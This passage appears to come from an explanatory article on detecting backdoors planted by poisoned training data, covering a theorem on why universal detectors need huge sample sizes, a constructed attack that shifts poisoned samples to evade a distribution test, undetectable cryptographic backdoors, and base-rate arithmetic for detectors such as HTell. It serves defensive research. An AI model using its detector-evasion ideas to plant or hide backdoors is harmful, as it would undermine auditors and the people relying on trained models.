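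A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean data is drawn uniformly from a million possible samples. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of them, or 0.1% of the total (β = 0.001), and draws the whole training set from those. The defender knows the clean distribution but not the secret list. Each sample looks normal on its own, so the only clue is that samples repeat too often. With 1,000 possible values, a repeat becomes likely after about 40 draws. The formula also gives a minimum of 40 samples for a risk of 10%.

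An image can take far more than a million possible values. For the same risk and β, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector would need at least 10^942 training samples for MNIST and 10^3697 for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the formula gives a minimum of about 60.

They also construct an attack on detectors that reduce each sample to a single number and check whether those numbers follow the expected distribution. An attacker who knows how the detector calculates the number can flip a sample's label and shift its features so that the distribution stays the same. In a test with 150 samples, half of them poisoned, the attack changed the model's decisions but the detector found nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

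The theorem is about the worst case. For each detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it, but the attack may differ for each detector and be hard for a real attacker to find. The definition also doesn't require P_b to produce a working backdoor. In the example with a million samples, the attacker changes the data without necessarily changing how the model behaves. A defender who cares only about harmful behaviour has an easier task than the theorem's, though the constructed attack shows that a harmful change can also escape a known test.

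### What makes detection possible again

The result has exceptions. If clean and backdoored samples never overlap, β is 0 and the minimum disappears, because a defender who knows the clean distribution can recognize a sample that it could never produce. Detection is also possible when there are few possible samples. A sufficient condition is

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

With ten possible samples, 10% poisoning, β = 0.001 and a permitted risk of 10%, about 27,000 training samples are enough. This guarantee applies to a defender who has both the training set and the clean distribution, not to someone who has only the model.

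Knowing the attack helps much more. If a defender knows both distributions, a standard statistical test gives the lowest possible risk. Pichler and colleagues also show that if the distributions are known to belong to certain restricted sets, a defender with the training set and enough clean samples can do almost as well without knowing either distribution exactly.

Practical detectors rely on restrictions of this sort. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, MM-BD assumes that one class has an unusually large lead, and DeBackdoor assumes a trigger from its list. These assumptions hold for many known attacks, so high detection rates don't contradict the theorem. But an attacker who knows a detector's assumption can try to violate it, as the frozen-head attack does with HTell's. Pichler and colleagues recommend that designers state their assumptions and test against attackers who adapt to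 them.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can backdoor some kinds of model so that no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly trained ones.

### Ten backdoored models among 10,000

A detector can work well and still be wrong about most of the models it flags. In Yu and colleagues' main test, HTell detected 99.03% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of clean ones. Suppose an auditor uses a detector with these rates on 10,000 models, of which 10 have planted backdoors. This 0.1% prevalence is assumed, since nobody knows the real figure. On average, the detector would flag about 10 backdoored models and 211 clean ones.

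On average, the detector flags 9.9 of the 10 backdoored models. It also flags 2.11% of the 9,990 clean ones, or about 211. The share of alarms that are right is

9.9 / (9.9 + 210.8) = 4.5%

So about 21 of every 22 flagged models are clean. In Yu and colleagues' test, more than 99% of the flagged models were backdoored, but the test included 4,850 backdoored models and only 426 clean ones. The table shows how strongly the share of flagged models that are backdoored depends on prevalence.

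| Backdoored models in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 211 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 211 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 99 | 209 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 190 | 84% |

The FPR is also uncertain. It comes from 9 false alarms among 426 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 4%. At those rates, there would be about 100 to 400 false alarms among the 10,000 models, even if they resembled those in the test.

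The scan is still useful because it reduces the auditor's list from 10,000 models to 221. At these rates, passing is also strong evidence that a model has no backdoor. About 1 in 100,000 models that pass has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all the models scanned.

A second test can make the alarms much more reliable. If it has the same rates as the first test and its errors are independent of the first test's, it also flags 9.8 of the 9.9 backdoored models but only 4.4 of the 211 clean ones, so about 69% of the remaining alarms are right. However, the two tests together miss an average of 0.2 backdoored models instead of 0.1.

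Independence here means that a clean model wrongly flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other clean model to be wrongly flagged by the second. Natural backdoors make this doubtful, because two detectors that look for easily reached classes may detect the same shortcut. If half of the 211 clean models have shortcuts that always set off both tests, about 108 false alarms remain, and only 8% of the alarms are correct. The clean TrojAI models that fooled at least half of the teams suggest that such shared errors occur.

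The second test should therefore use different evidence, and an auditor could get it by comparing the flagged model with another model trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues found that natural backdoors can carry over between models fine-tuned on the same dataset, so a trigger that works on both models may have come from the data. If the trigger works only on the flagged model, the auditor has more reason to suspect tampering after the data was collected. But a backdoor from poisoned shared data would also work on both models, so it would look natural in this comparison.
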